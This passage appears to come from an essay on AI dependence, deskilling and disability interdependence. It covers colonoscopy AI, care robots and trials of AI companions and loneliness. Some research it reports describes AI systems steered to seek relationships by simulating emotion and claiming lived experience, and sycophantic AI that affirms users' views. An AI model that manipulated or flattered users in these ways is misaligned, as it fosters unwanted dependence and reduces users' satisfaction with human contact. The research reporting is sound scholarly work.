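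Someone who raises this objection can accept the numbers and still ask why they matter more than the results people get with the tool. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If AI were always available and worked this well, patients would be better off with an endoscopist who used it, even one whose unaided skill had slipped.

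Tests without AI also miss what people gain from using it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 percent described doing work that had been beyond their reach before AI. These developers were judging their own abilities, and they work for a company that sells AI. But even if all of them were right, a test with the AI switched off could miss the change.

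Still, there are often good reasons to care about unaided ability. The Polish centres switched the AI off on some days, so the care of 648 patients depended on unaided detection. The disability objection shows that a critic must give a reason like this for each skill rather than assume that every loss of unaided ability matters.

### Skills people can give up and skills they need to judge the tool

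People can often give up a skill safely if they can still tell when the tool that replaces it has gone wrong. Noticing an error usually takes less skill than doing the task. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a bill of £4,000 for two sandwiches is a mistake.

People who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to judge its work. Shen and Tamkin chose to test developers on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts rather than on writing code, because people need these skills to supervise code written by AI. The largest gap between the developers who had used AI and those who had not was in finding errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. If this result holds up outside a one-hour experiment, it is more worrying than a loss of coding speed would be.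 Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which people who let AI do their thinking lose the skills they need to judge how far to trust it, and then trust it with more. This prediction is plausible, but none of the studies above followed people closely enough to observe it.

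Keeping a skill doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Yao cites research in which experienced radiologists, as well as novices, made more misdiagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. A rule that made professionals keep up their unaided skills would therefore solve only part of the problem.

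People don't always need to be able to do a task themselves to judge a tool that does it. Someone who has never been able to do arithmetic can check a calculator's answer by repeating the sum on a second calculator or asking a friend. Many disabled people use a tool because they can't do the task without it, so a rule that all users must be able to check an AI's work unaided would exclude them. A fairer rule would require only that users have some reliable way to find out when the AI is wrong.

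Someone who uses a chatbot to plan each day can probably forget how to fit eight tasks into it without much harm, because they will notice a bad timetable by lunchtime. But if they lose their sense of which tasks matter, they will have no basis for judging the plan.

### Skills that learners have yet to form

The disability critique of independence has much less force when the point of an activity is to learn, as when a pupil practises fractions. Children also don't yet know which skills they will want. A seven-year-old who never learns to read loses options they can't yet imagine, while an adult who gives up mental arithmetic has some idea of what they are losing.

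Applying this too widely can do harm. Clinicians once made power wheelchairs a last resort, and adults could use the same reasoning to keep useful software from children today. If a teacher takes away the software that reads aloud to a dyslexic girl writing a history essay, the girl may get some reading practice, but she will learn less history. The case for taking a tool away depends on whether the lesson is meant to teach the skill the tool replaces, and whether the child can learn that skill with reasonable time and effort. It is possible that neither is true in a history lesson.

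Even where both are true, taking the tool away may not be necessary. Bastani and colleagues largely prevented the harm by instructing the chatbot to give hints, and students who used that version also did far better in practice sessions. Schools that treat reliance as the problem may ban both versions, although only the one without those instructions did much harm.

### Skills that other people count on

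Some skills matter because other people will need them if a system fails. A passenger relies on the pilot to fly the plane when the autopilot can't, and has no chance to test the pilot beforehand. If an endoscopist's skill declines, the patient is the one who may develop cancer. So even if an endoscopist has thought it over and is happy to depend on AI, that doesn't settle whether the dependence is acceptable, because patients bear much of the risk.

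In a letter also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a shift in skills is not harmful in itself. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They say this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues agree that the question needs better trials and describe their own study as meant to generate hypotheses.

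If AI does help endoscopists find more adenomas, having them practice without it gives the patients seen on those days a worse examination so that later patients will be safer. Simulation, which van de Sande and colleagues mention as an alternative, would avoid this.

An institution also needs to keep the skill to work without AI, but not necessarily in every member of staff. A hospital could keep a few endoscopists in practice and call on them when the software fails, much as offices train some of their staff in first aid. Similarly, someone who depends on a planning chatbot can keep last week's plan on paper or have a friend who would help. These precautions protect a person against an outage without requiring them to become self-sufficient, but they protect less well if the company withdraws the product for good.

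### The driver and the endoscopist

A driver who can't navigate by the stars and an endoscopist who can no longer spot a lesion without AI both depend on a machine for something their predecessors would have done unaided, but few people would worry about the driver.

The driver can check the GPS without knowing how to navigate by the stars. Road signs show whether the route is right, and the driver will discover a wrong route on arrival, if not before. If the GPS fails, the driver can use a map or ask someone for directions. Nobody else relies on the driver to navigate by the stars, although the crew of a small boat in mid-ocean might reasonably want one person on board who can.

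The endoscopist has no equivalent of a road sign to reveal a missed adenoma. If the AI marks something harmless, a laboratory can examine a sample and correct the mistake. But if it fails to mark an adenoma, the patient goes home, and the mistake may come to light only years later as cancer. During the examination, the only protection against a missed lesion is someone who can see it without a prompt, which is the skill the endoscopist has lost. The danger is greatest in cases the software handles poorly. Pedersen and colleagues warn that in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, abnormal tissue can look different from the images used to train their system, so it may go undetected.

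The endoscopist's dependence is therefore more dangerous than the driver's, but this is because of how colonoscopy and its software work now. The two cases would be more alike if the software missed much less than people do, or if there were a way to discover its mistakes without relying on the endoscopist's eye, such as a second, independent system that checks the same video.

Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. The researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed, and found that these were no more common with AI. A health service can use such counts to judge the tool even if no individual doctor could have caught its mistakes, but they come too late to help the women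 whose cancers the screening missed.

If colonoscopy software reached that point, a hospital could reasonably let most of its endoscopists lose the skill of spotting adenomas unaided. It would still need a plan for when the software was down, such as keeping a few endoscopists in practice or postponing appointments.

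## Interdependence among disabled people, helpers and assistive technology

Interdependence is a relation in which the parties rely on and contribute to one another, though not always equally or at the same time. For example, if a hospital keeps a few endoscopists in practice for days when its software fails, the other staff rely on them on those days and help them in other ways the rest of the year. Many disabled activists and scholars now think interdependence describes their lives better than independence does, and some think it is a better goal.

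Unlike dependence, interdependence must be mutual and need not involve anyone's important needs. A newborn depends on its parents, who don't rely on it for food or shelter. Two friends who check each other's essays are interdependent even if each could manage alone. Interdependence also differs from cooperation. Two shops on the same street can bring each other customers while competing for every sale, and two people can cooperate to carry a table that either could carry alone.

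Some writers stretch the word "interdependence" to cover infrastructure. Jang and colleagues describe a wheelchair user's reliance on roads and electricity as interdependence with the built environment. But a road does not depend on the wheelchair user, and the people who maintain it rely on her only as a taxpayer. If that is enough, everyone is interdependent with almost everyone else, and we can no longer use the word to identify who contributes or who has a say.

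### Mingus and disability justice

Mia Mingus, a disabled writer and activist, uses "interdependence" to mean a political practice. In Yildiz and Gerling's summary, disabled people free themselves through mutual aid and collective care, and reject the ideal of managing alone. In a 2017 lecture for the Longmore Institute, Mingus spoke about "access intimacy" and the importance of relationships with people who understand and work to meet one's access needs. Jang and colleagues read Mingus as insisting that disabled people direct the relations they rely on.

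In *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design*, Bennett (2020) credits the shift from independence to interdependence largely to activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, many of them also queer, trans, Black or Indigenous. These activists argued that government programmes, such as rehabilitation for veterans after the Second World War, had mostly served white disabled people, leaving other disabled people to rely on one another. Their practical advice includes sharing routes home for safety and dividing a group's tasks according to what each person does well.

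This history helps explain why disability justice is wary of the state. Yildiz and Gerling quote a version of its principle on interdependence in which people meet each other's needs "knowing that state solutions inevitably extend into further control over lives". The Independent Living movement wants the state to pay for personal assistance and leave the disabled person in charge of it. Both movements want disabled people to control the help they receive, but they disagree about whether people can take state funding without accepting state supervision.

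### Crip technoscience

"Crip" is an insult that some disabled people have reclaimed. In their *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, Aimi Hamraie and Kelly Fritsch use "crip technoscience" to mean the ways disabled people make, alter and criticise technology, and they call interdependence a political technology. This could mean that organising help among people can change who gets into a building or a meeting, much as installing a ramp can.

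The manifesto treats disabled people as experts on technology rather than as its recipients, and Bennett gives an example of how others overlook that expertise. The kitchenware company OXO says that its founder, Sam Farber, created its wide-handled vegetable peeler because his wife, Betsey, who had arthritis, struggled with a metal one. When the disabled activist Liz Jackson interviewed her decades later, Betsey Farber said that the comfortable handles had been her idea. "I will probably go down in history as having arthritis", she told Jackson. If she was right, the company's story presents one of the peeler's designers as merely the person it was designed for.

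But not every disabled person wants to be a designer. Bennett ran workshops in which disabled people made models of things they had adapted or invented. One participant, Carrie, who uses a wheelchair, asked whether she should have to keep making stools to reach a surface to cook on. "That feels like a job title I don't want", she said. She wanted to benefit from design work done by someone else.

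### The 2018 framework for assistive technology

*Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, by Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), brought these ideas to researchers who design assistive technology. *The Interdependence-Human Activity Assistive Technology Model (I-HAAT)*, by Lee, Feldner and colleagues (2022), reproduces Bennett, Brady and Branham's diagram contrasting independence with interdependence. The independence half shows a non-disabled person as a whole circle and a disabled person as a circle with a gap that assistive technology fills. The interdependence half shows three whole circles, all labelled "person" and none marked as disabled, with lines joining each of them to the others, to the technology and to the environment.

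Jang and colleagues list the framework's four principles:

1. Look at the relations between people, technologies and environments.
2. Show how people give and receive help mutually.
3. Highlight what disabled people contribute.
4. Challenge hierarchies that rank people by ability.

One of the framework's cases follows a couple, William and Emily, on a shopping trip, and Bennett's dissertation gives a transcript of part of it. William lost much of his sight seven years earlier and uses a white cane. Emily has had little sight since birth and has a guide dog. In the transcript, they can't find the way out of a pharmacy. Emily offers three times to find the door before William agrees. She takes the lead, wondering aloud where they are going. She tells the dog to find the door, and the dog takes them to it, but the door doesn't open. William realises that it isn't automatic, walks round Emily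 and the dog, and holds it open for them.

Under the first principle, a researcher would examine how the couple, the dog, the cane, the aisles and the door affected one another, whereas a researcher interested in independence might ask whether William or Emily could have left the shop alone. Under the second, the researcher would notice that Emily got William to the door and he got her through it. Under the third, they would notice that two disabled people did all the work of making the shop usable, with no help from a sighted person. The fourth matters because anyone who ranked the couple by how much they could see might have put William in front, when in fact he followed Emily because she had the dog.

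A navigation app that gives directions through headphones could make it harder for the user to talk to a companion. In *Interdependence in Action*, Vincenzi, Taylor and Stumpf (2021) studied visually impaired people walking with sighted guides. They recommend designing AI tools to support coordination between the person and their guide, rather than only helping people navigate alone.

Bennett and her co-authors present the framework as a complement to independence and as "one possible orientation to, not a prescription for" research and design. Their cases, which come from their own work, show that the framework helps an observer notice things they might otherwise miss, but not that tools designed with it work better. The framework also gives no rule for deciding when a tool should help someone act alone and when it should help people act together.

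### How accessibility researchers have used the idea

Researchers took up the framework quickly, but often without its politics. Yildiz and Gerling reviewed 70 papers on accessible technology that engaged with interdependence, and 37 of them gave no clear definition of it. Fifty cited only work from their own field, human-computer interaction, and six cited articles or blog posts by disabled activists. Most used the idea to interpret their findings, and only six used it to design or evaluate something. Although interdependence is about people relying on one another, 36 of the 49 papers about a particular technology dealt with technology for a single user.

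If anything, the review overstates how careful the field is, because Yildiz and Gerling excluded 32 papers that mentioned interdependence only superficially. However, a paper can use the idea well without citing Mingus. The 2018 framework draws on disability justice activists, so researchers who cite only that paper still have an indirect link to the activists' ideas.

The missing definitions matter more than the missing citations, because without a definition a paper can use "interdependent" as a polite word for "dependent". One paper in the review described disabled people's lives as "highly interdependent" with caregivers, family and support staff, but did not mention anything that disabled people do for them. A designer who understood interdependence this way could count making a disabled person easier to look after as a success, whether or not the person had any more say.

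### Relational sovereignty

Jang and colleagues propose letting the disabled person choose between independence and interdependence. They call this power "relational sovereignty", and it includes deciding when to act alone and when to act with others, and on what terms. They borrow the word "sovereignty" from Indigenous peoples' movements for self-government and stress that they do not want to displace those movements' political claims.

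This resembles the decisional control that the Independent Living movement demands, but Jang and colleagues put more weight on whether other people and systems uphold the person's decisions. In a meeting, for example, they would say a person has autonomy if given a chance to speak, and sovereignty if the group and the video platform also make sure nobody cuts them off.

Their matrix separates whether a person acts alone from who sets the terms. The examples come from papers they reviewed.

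| | Others set the terms ("conditional") | The person's own terms stand ("recognized") |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | Social virtual reality platforms favour speech, which isolates users who don't speak. | An institution offers quiet spaces and flexible pacing, so people with chronic illness can withdraw to rest without losing future support. |
| **Acting with others** | Families seeking a device for a child wait months for insurers, who may refuse it as not "evidence-based". | People who stutter help design video-call features that hold their turn to speak, and the group respects them. |

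According to Jang and colleagues, the left-hand column is what people have traditionally experienced as dependence. They define dependence as having terms imposed from outside without being able to negotiate or refuse them, so even someone acting alone can be dependent. Designers should therefore try to move people from left to right rather than from the bottom row to the top. One paper in their review describes a smartwatch that was meant to make children more autonomous. It reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with them, which moved the children up the table but not to the right.

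Like Oliver's use of the word, this definition usefully directs attention to things that reformers can change. Ed Roberts depended on his assistants in the ordinary sense but not in Jang and colleagues' sense, at least where he set the terms.

But the definition leaves out the danger that help will stop. Jang and colleagues cite research on how support can collapse when the one person who champions accessibility at an institution leaves. A disabled employee there might have had full control over that support until it ended. We need a word for how badly off she would be without it, and "dependence" is the usual one.

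The matrix also doesn't cover what should happen when people want different terms. One feature that people who stutter proposed was a cool-off period that stops fluent speakers from coming straight back into the conversation. A fluent speaker who disliked this rule and couldn't refuse it would be subject to terms imposed by others, yet it would be odd to call that speaker dependent. The rule seems fair because it gives everyone a chance to speak, but knowing who set the rule isn't enough to settle whether it is fair.

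Jang and colleagues chose 90 papers that were rich in theory from a set of 605, so their review can't show how common each quadrant is. The papers are in English and come mostly from institutions in the Global North.

### Blind people and their helpers in India

In *Help and The Social Construction of Access*, Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024) used interviews and a video-diary study to learn how people with visual impairments in India and their companions navigate indoors. Help was a central way of getting around both physical and social barriers, but it also took work.

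The researchers distinguish self-initiated, serendipitous and obligatory interdependencies. For example, a blind man in a shopping centre might ask a shopkeeper for directions (self-initiated), a stranger might happen to offer him an arm (serendipitous), or he might have no way to get to the right floor without someone's help (obligatory). The obligatory kind is important for the argument because it shows that people can be interdependent without choosing to be. Help that he can't refuse belongs on the left of the matrix, however kind the helper is.

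A more accessible building might make some obligatory help optional for him. But the study does not suggest that designers should try to eliminate help, and a device designed as if its user were always alone would poorly suit people who often work with others.

### Objections from within disability scholarship

Eva Kittay worries that talk of interdependence can hide people who are simply dependent. Her daughter needs care and can't return it in kind. Emphasizing disabled people's contributions might suggest that people deserve support because they contribute, which would make her daughter's claim to support look weak.

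A defender of interdependence can reply that it doesn't have to be symmetrical, and that someone who can't do any household task may still bring a family a great deal of joy. That is often true, but joy is a poor basis for a right to care, because someone whom nobody enjoys looking after needs care just as much. Kittay's objection succeeds against using interdependence to explain why people deserve help, but not against using it only to describe what happened in the pharmacy.

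The social policy researchers Michael Fine and Caroline Glendinning object on more political grounds. In Yildiz and Gerling's summary, they think the appeal of interdependence reflects a reluctance to face hard political, economic and moral questions about securing long-term support. People can easily agree that everyone needs others without settling, for example, who will pay for a night-time carer.

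Some activists share this concern. During the California wildfires and power cuts of 2019, disabled organisers raised money for generators and air purifiers and distributed them to people who needed them to breathe. Stacey Milbern, a leading organiser, criticised others for romanticising this work because doing so let institutions avoid responsibility. Activists can help each other and make demands of the government at the same time, as Milbern did. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that mutual aid can replace public support, since someone on a ventilator needs electricity whether or not they know any organisers.

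The scholar and activist Akemi Nishida writes of "messy dependency", in which people have different amounts of power and some do much more of the physical and emotional work than others. Nishida objects to the idea that people neatly take turns helping each other. Mingus also warns that care relationships can reinforce inequality if people ignore these differences in work and power.

Bennett's dissertation describes Joseph, who is blind, and Gwen, his long-time sighted guide and friend, returning a trolley to a church. Gwen opened doors and told him when to go straight and when to turn. They had loaded more tables onto the trolley and were wheeling it back outside when Joseph asked where they were going, and Gwen realized their mistake. Bennett thinks they clearly cared about each other, but Gwen's instructions left Joseph little to do but respond. With more room to contribute, he might have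 told her about things he could hear or feel.

The arrangement can also be unfair to helpers. Bennett, who is blind, thanks colleagues who formatted documents and helped with inaccessible software on top of their own jobs. They got little professional credit, and once others noticed how caring they were, more people asked them for help. Paying people for this work would make it fairer, though it would not settle who gives the instructions. As Bennett writes, "interdependence is not a utopia", and an arrangement is not necessarily good just because two people rely on each other.

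Many disabled people still want to do some things alone. Jang and colleagues found that people wanted both more individual control and more collective support, and that what one person experienced as abandonment, another described as finally being left alone. People can also want both a tool and a helper. In *Living Disability Theory* (Hofmann, Kasnitz and colleagues, 2020), the anthropologist Devva Kasnitz, whose dystonia affects movement and speech, describes speaking through a human "revoicer" who repeats Kasnitz's words for listeners. Kasnitz is also still waiting for a typing system that works well enough to get ideas across to others.

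The 2018 framework allows for this because it was meant only to complement independence. Some later research is less careful. Yildiz and Gerling found 25 papers that defined interdependence in relation to independence, either as its opposite or as a way past its limits. They also describe a paper that warns of "undesired dependency" when inaccessible technology forces disabled people to ask others for help. If a blind woman's banking app doesn't work with her screen reader, she may have to ask a neighbour to read out her balance. Even if the neighbour is glad to help and receives favours in return, the woman would probably prefer an app that lets her keep her finances private.

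## Whether a person and an AI can be interdependent

A blind woman could photograph her bank balance on a screen and ask an AI to read it out, instead of asking a neighbour. The neighbour might need a favour from her later, but the AI won't. So her relation to the AI may not be interdependent, even if her relation to the neighbour is.

### The reciprocity objection

The case against using the word has two premises.

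1. Two parties are interdependent only if each has needs or aims, however minor, that the other helps to meet.
2. An AI system has no needs or aims of its own that its user helps to meet.
3. So a user and an AI are not interdependent, and the user simply relies on the AI.

On the shopping trip that Bennett described, Emily relied on her guide dog to find the door, and the dog relied on her for food. William relied on his cane, which needed nothing from him. If premise 2 is true, an AI is like the cane in this respect, even though it can hold a conversation.

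Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, made an early version of this objection about robots in aged care. They argued that relationships with people and animals are rewarding partly because the other party has needs and so makes unexpected, often inconvenient demands, and that something entirely at our disposal is a thing rather than a potential friend. Makers of robot pets therefore had a dilemma. They built pets that sulked when their owners ignored them but also advertised them as less demanding than real animals, and an owner could always switch them off.

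*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that an AI can ask for favours and make users feel they should give something back, such as more data or money, which benefits the provider. Someone who stays up late to console a chatbot isn't meeting any need of the chatbot's, though they may be helping the company that runs it.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that whether the AI reciprocates is largely irrelevant, because the relationship gets its significance from the user's perception of being in one. That is plausible as a claim about psychology, since people's feelings for a chatbot can affect them whether or not it feels anything. But interdependence concerns who actually relies on whom, and a user's belief that a chatbot needs them doesn't make it rely on them.

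### The people behind the AI

One reply is that the user is interdependent with the people behind the AI. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* describes the real transaction as one between the user and the company that provides the system. The company relies on its users for revenue and data. Workers who rate the model's answers or maintain its data centres rely on the company for wages, and users rely on these workers. If the company trains later models on conversations, one user's corrections may also improve the answers that others get.

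This reply shows that AI use involves people who contribute to one another. But a company with hundreds of millions of users will hardly notice losing one of them, while that person may be unable to get through the day without the product. The blind woman's neighbour, by contrast, would notice if she stopped speaking to him. Users matter to the company mainly as a group, and they have few ways to act together. The reply also leaves open whether the terms are fair. Calling the arrangement interdependent could obscure the company's power to withdraw a model that people are attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

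Another reply is that Jang and colleagues suggest people can be interdependent with roads, so they can be interdependent with an AI too. But this sense of "interdependent" is too loose, because it would also apply to William and his cane.

A better version of the claim is that an AI can join people who are already interdependent. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (2026) observes that many disabled people ordinarily get complex work done by working with others, and it proposes designing AI agents for groups of people with different abilities. In one of the roles it describes, the AI makes suggestions that its human collaborators evaluate and refine on their own terms. For example, a deaf researcher and a hearing colleague might write a report together, with an AI captioning their discussions and suggesting changes to the draft. The two would rely on each other and on the AI. The framework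 is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it with disabled people who work this way. It also doesn't cover someone who uses a chatbot alone.

### Whether an AI could have needs

Premise 2 might not stay true. In *Embracing Ava*, the disability scholar Chaim McNamee imagines a conscious digital mind in a world built for people with bodies. It is at the mercy of programmers who value it only for its labour. McNamee suggests that such a mind might count as disabled and would need support, community and accommodation. McNamee calls this possibility speculative and develops it through the film *Ex Machina*, so the essay shows only that an AI with needs is imaginable.

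Users' impressions of whether an AI is conscious are poor evidence either way, because developers can change them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations so that some people got a version that sought a relationship, for example by simulating emotion and claiming lived experience, and others got a version that avoided one. By the end, people with relationship-seeking versions scored about 5 percentage points higher on a measure of believing that AI really is conscious, though they had learned nothing new about whether it is.

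Even if an AI had interests, its users might not serve them. Asking it for a meal plan might do nothing for it, and the company would still decide whether it ran. An AI that had needs but couldn't refuse work would be more like a preindustrial servant than like Emily or William. Anyone who answers the objection by saying that AI systems have interests should therefore worry about how people use those systems.

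### Help without concern

Relying on something that has no needs, such as a wheelchair, isn't necessarily bad, but care may be different. Care ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that includes Kittay's work on dependency, treats care as a relationship as well as a set of tasks. On that view, help from something that can't be concerned about anyone may be inferior, however well it does the tasks.

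Sparrow and Sparrow argue that using robots to provide emotional care is unethical. People want to be loved and cared for, not just to believe they are, which is why most would refuse to spend their lives in a machine of pleasant illusions. Robots can't care about anyone, so people who feel cared for by a robot are usually mistaken, and whoever gave them the robot for that purpose has deceived them.

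This argument is weaker against chatbots whose users know what they are talking to. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, most participants still believed that AI wasn't truly conscious, yet 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Sparrow and Sparrow would count some unconscious reactions as delusions too, but that standard would make people who cry at films deluded.

They also doubt that robots would give older people more control over their lives. When a cleaner moves a chair at a resident's request, one person treats another's wishes as important. A robot could move the chair but could not give that recognition. This is a good objection to the Independent Living movement's idea that what matters is control over a decision, regardless of who or what carries it out. But people don't need recognition from everyone who moves their furniture. How much they lose when a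 machine does it may depend on their other relationships, so a man whose only visitor is the cleaner may lose a great deal, and a woman with friends and a job may lose nothing.

In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (2009), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied to Sparrow and Sparrow that much human care involves little concern either. Carers have too many patients, much of the work is routine, and professionals are expected to keep some emotional distance. It is arguably less degrading to be treated like a thing by a machine than by a person. Coeckelbergh argued that if we demanded deep feeling from carers, we would have to reject many existing practices along with the robots.

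He proposed judging each use separately against ten capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers necessary for a life with dignity. They include bodily health, emotional attachments, living with others and control over one's environment. A lifting robot might help with a patient's health but not with emotional attachments, so the patient would still need company.

Coeckelbergh also imagined a "Care Experience Machine" that gives patients the experience of all the care they need without any human involvement. He shared the common intuition that plugging patients in would be wrong, but found it hard to say exactly why. One reason could be that nobody would know or care how the patients were doing. That reason would not apply to using a machine to lift someone whose friends visit every day.

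The comparison with existing care shows that a machine need not be worse than a hurried, indifferent carer. It doesn't show that either is good enough, and a care home could also improve care by hiring more staff. Coeckelbergh answered that machines could take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for patients, but that depends on whether managers let staff use the time that way.

### Why some disabled people prefer a machine

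Human concern can also be tiring to receive. In *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants*, Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) studied the views of 18 Norwegians who need physical help. The University of Agder's article about this research, *People are positive towards care robots*, reports that one person found it tiring always to be nice and thankful to an assistant, and said it felt like being at work. Others felt uneasy about asking for help with tedious, repetitive tasks. For example, someone who can't use their arms may need help with each crisp they eat.

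For these people, a robot's lack of needs is an advantage. The reciprocity objection explains why "interdependent" is the wrong word for a person's relation to a robot, but not why these people should want an interdependent relation every time they eat a snack.

The evidence on intimate tasks is mixed. ARIIA, an Australian aged-care research body, reports that some older adults considered a robotic shower more private than having a carer present, although they worried about safety. Caregivers interviewed for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) thought robots could protect patients' dignity when they needed help with mobility or bodily care, because patients would feel less exposed. The caregivers were more sceptical of robots that replaced human interaction.

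But in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (2025), by Sørensen and the same co-authors, nine disabled people valued a robot for practical jobs but not for personal care. They had watched a humanoid robot, 186 cm tall with grippers for hands, tidy up and fetch water in a mock apartment. It appeared to act by itself, but the researchers revealed at the end that an operator in the next room was controlling it. People may reasonably feel differently about being washed by a machine like that than about standing in an automated shower.

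People who need care may also judge robots differently from people who don't. In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, participants who did not yet need care rated robot carers well below human ones, while those who did need it rated the two about the same. Much of the public objection to care robots comes from people who do not yet need care. Their views still matter because many of them will need it one day, but they may be mistaken about what they will mind then.

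### Whether AI companions relieve loneliness

People often feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after daily chatbot sessions over a week. Scores fell by about a fifth on average during a session, and people had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness also declined over the week in a control group, perhaps because participants found the researchers' daily check-ins caring.

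Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among the 183 participants. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few people, the trial could have missed small effects in either direction.

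The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another trial, in which its researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot improved mood more than journaling did, and its messages contained more signs of empathy than the human partners' messages. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggested that people need a chance to "give something back".

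If Li is right, the lack of reciprocity is a practical drawback, because users can't be useful to a chatbot. But the trial didn't vary whether students could help their partner, so this explanation is a guess. Students also have many people around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thought AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Because every group used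 AI, the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Critics of AI companions often cite this finding, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. For example, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly less emotionally dependent. The trial measured emotional dependence by asking about distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot. Someone could score high without depending on the chatbot for anything important, or score low despite being unable to organise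 a day without it.

Kirk and colleagues' trial gives better evidence about the AI's design, because they randomly varied how strongly it sought a relationship. People at first found the relationship-seeking versions much more engaging, but about 60 percent of this advantage had gone by the twentieth session. These versions still made people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, without improving their emotional or social health. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern is a better reason for concern than reliance alone, because these people's desire for the AI grew without more enjoyment or measurable benefit.

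### Whether AI displaces human contact

People who use AI for company might see less of other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, participants who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The associations were weak, and more than half of the participants had dropped out. The researchers measured AI use and human contact at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had less company.

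An AI could affect relationships without reducing the time people spend together. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. People whose AI affirmed their views spent as much time with others as people whose AI stayed neutral, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This small difference came from the AI's style rather than from using AI at all, so a developer could avoid it without reducing AI use.

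The best evidence that AI displaces human contact concerns ordinary tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with the one-day group as the control. About 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, but the difference was small, at a tenth of a standard deviation. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and spent no more time working. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

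When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8 percent of the group without AI mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. These exchanges are small examples of interdependence, and an assistant that answers every question removes the need for them.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported on their own social lives. About 26 percent of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the group without AI, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who couldn't do their job or plan a day without AI would probably refuse, so the trial provides little evidence about people who depend on it.

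Disabled people who depend on AI could have more contact with others if they lost it, but in a way they don't want. A student who calls his mother for a recipe can enjoy the call, and he could have looked the recipe up instead. A blind woman who loses access to AI and has to ask her neighbour about her bank balance has no such choice, but a measure that counts her conversations would record the change as an improvement.

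### Replacing human assistants with AI

Disabled people might lose the choice between a machine and a human helper if funders pay only for the machine. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that care homes would inevitably use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. Staffing made up 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and managers were under pressure to save money. Home-care programmes were already strictly limiting hours. For many frail older people, the staff who wash them or clean their rooms are their only regular human contact, so even a robot that only cleaned could leave them with nobody to talk to.

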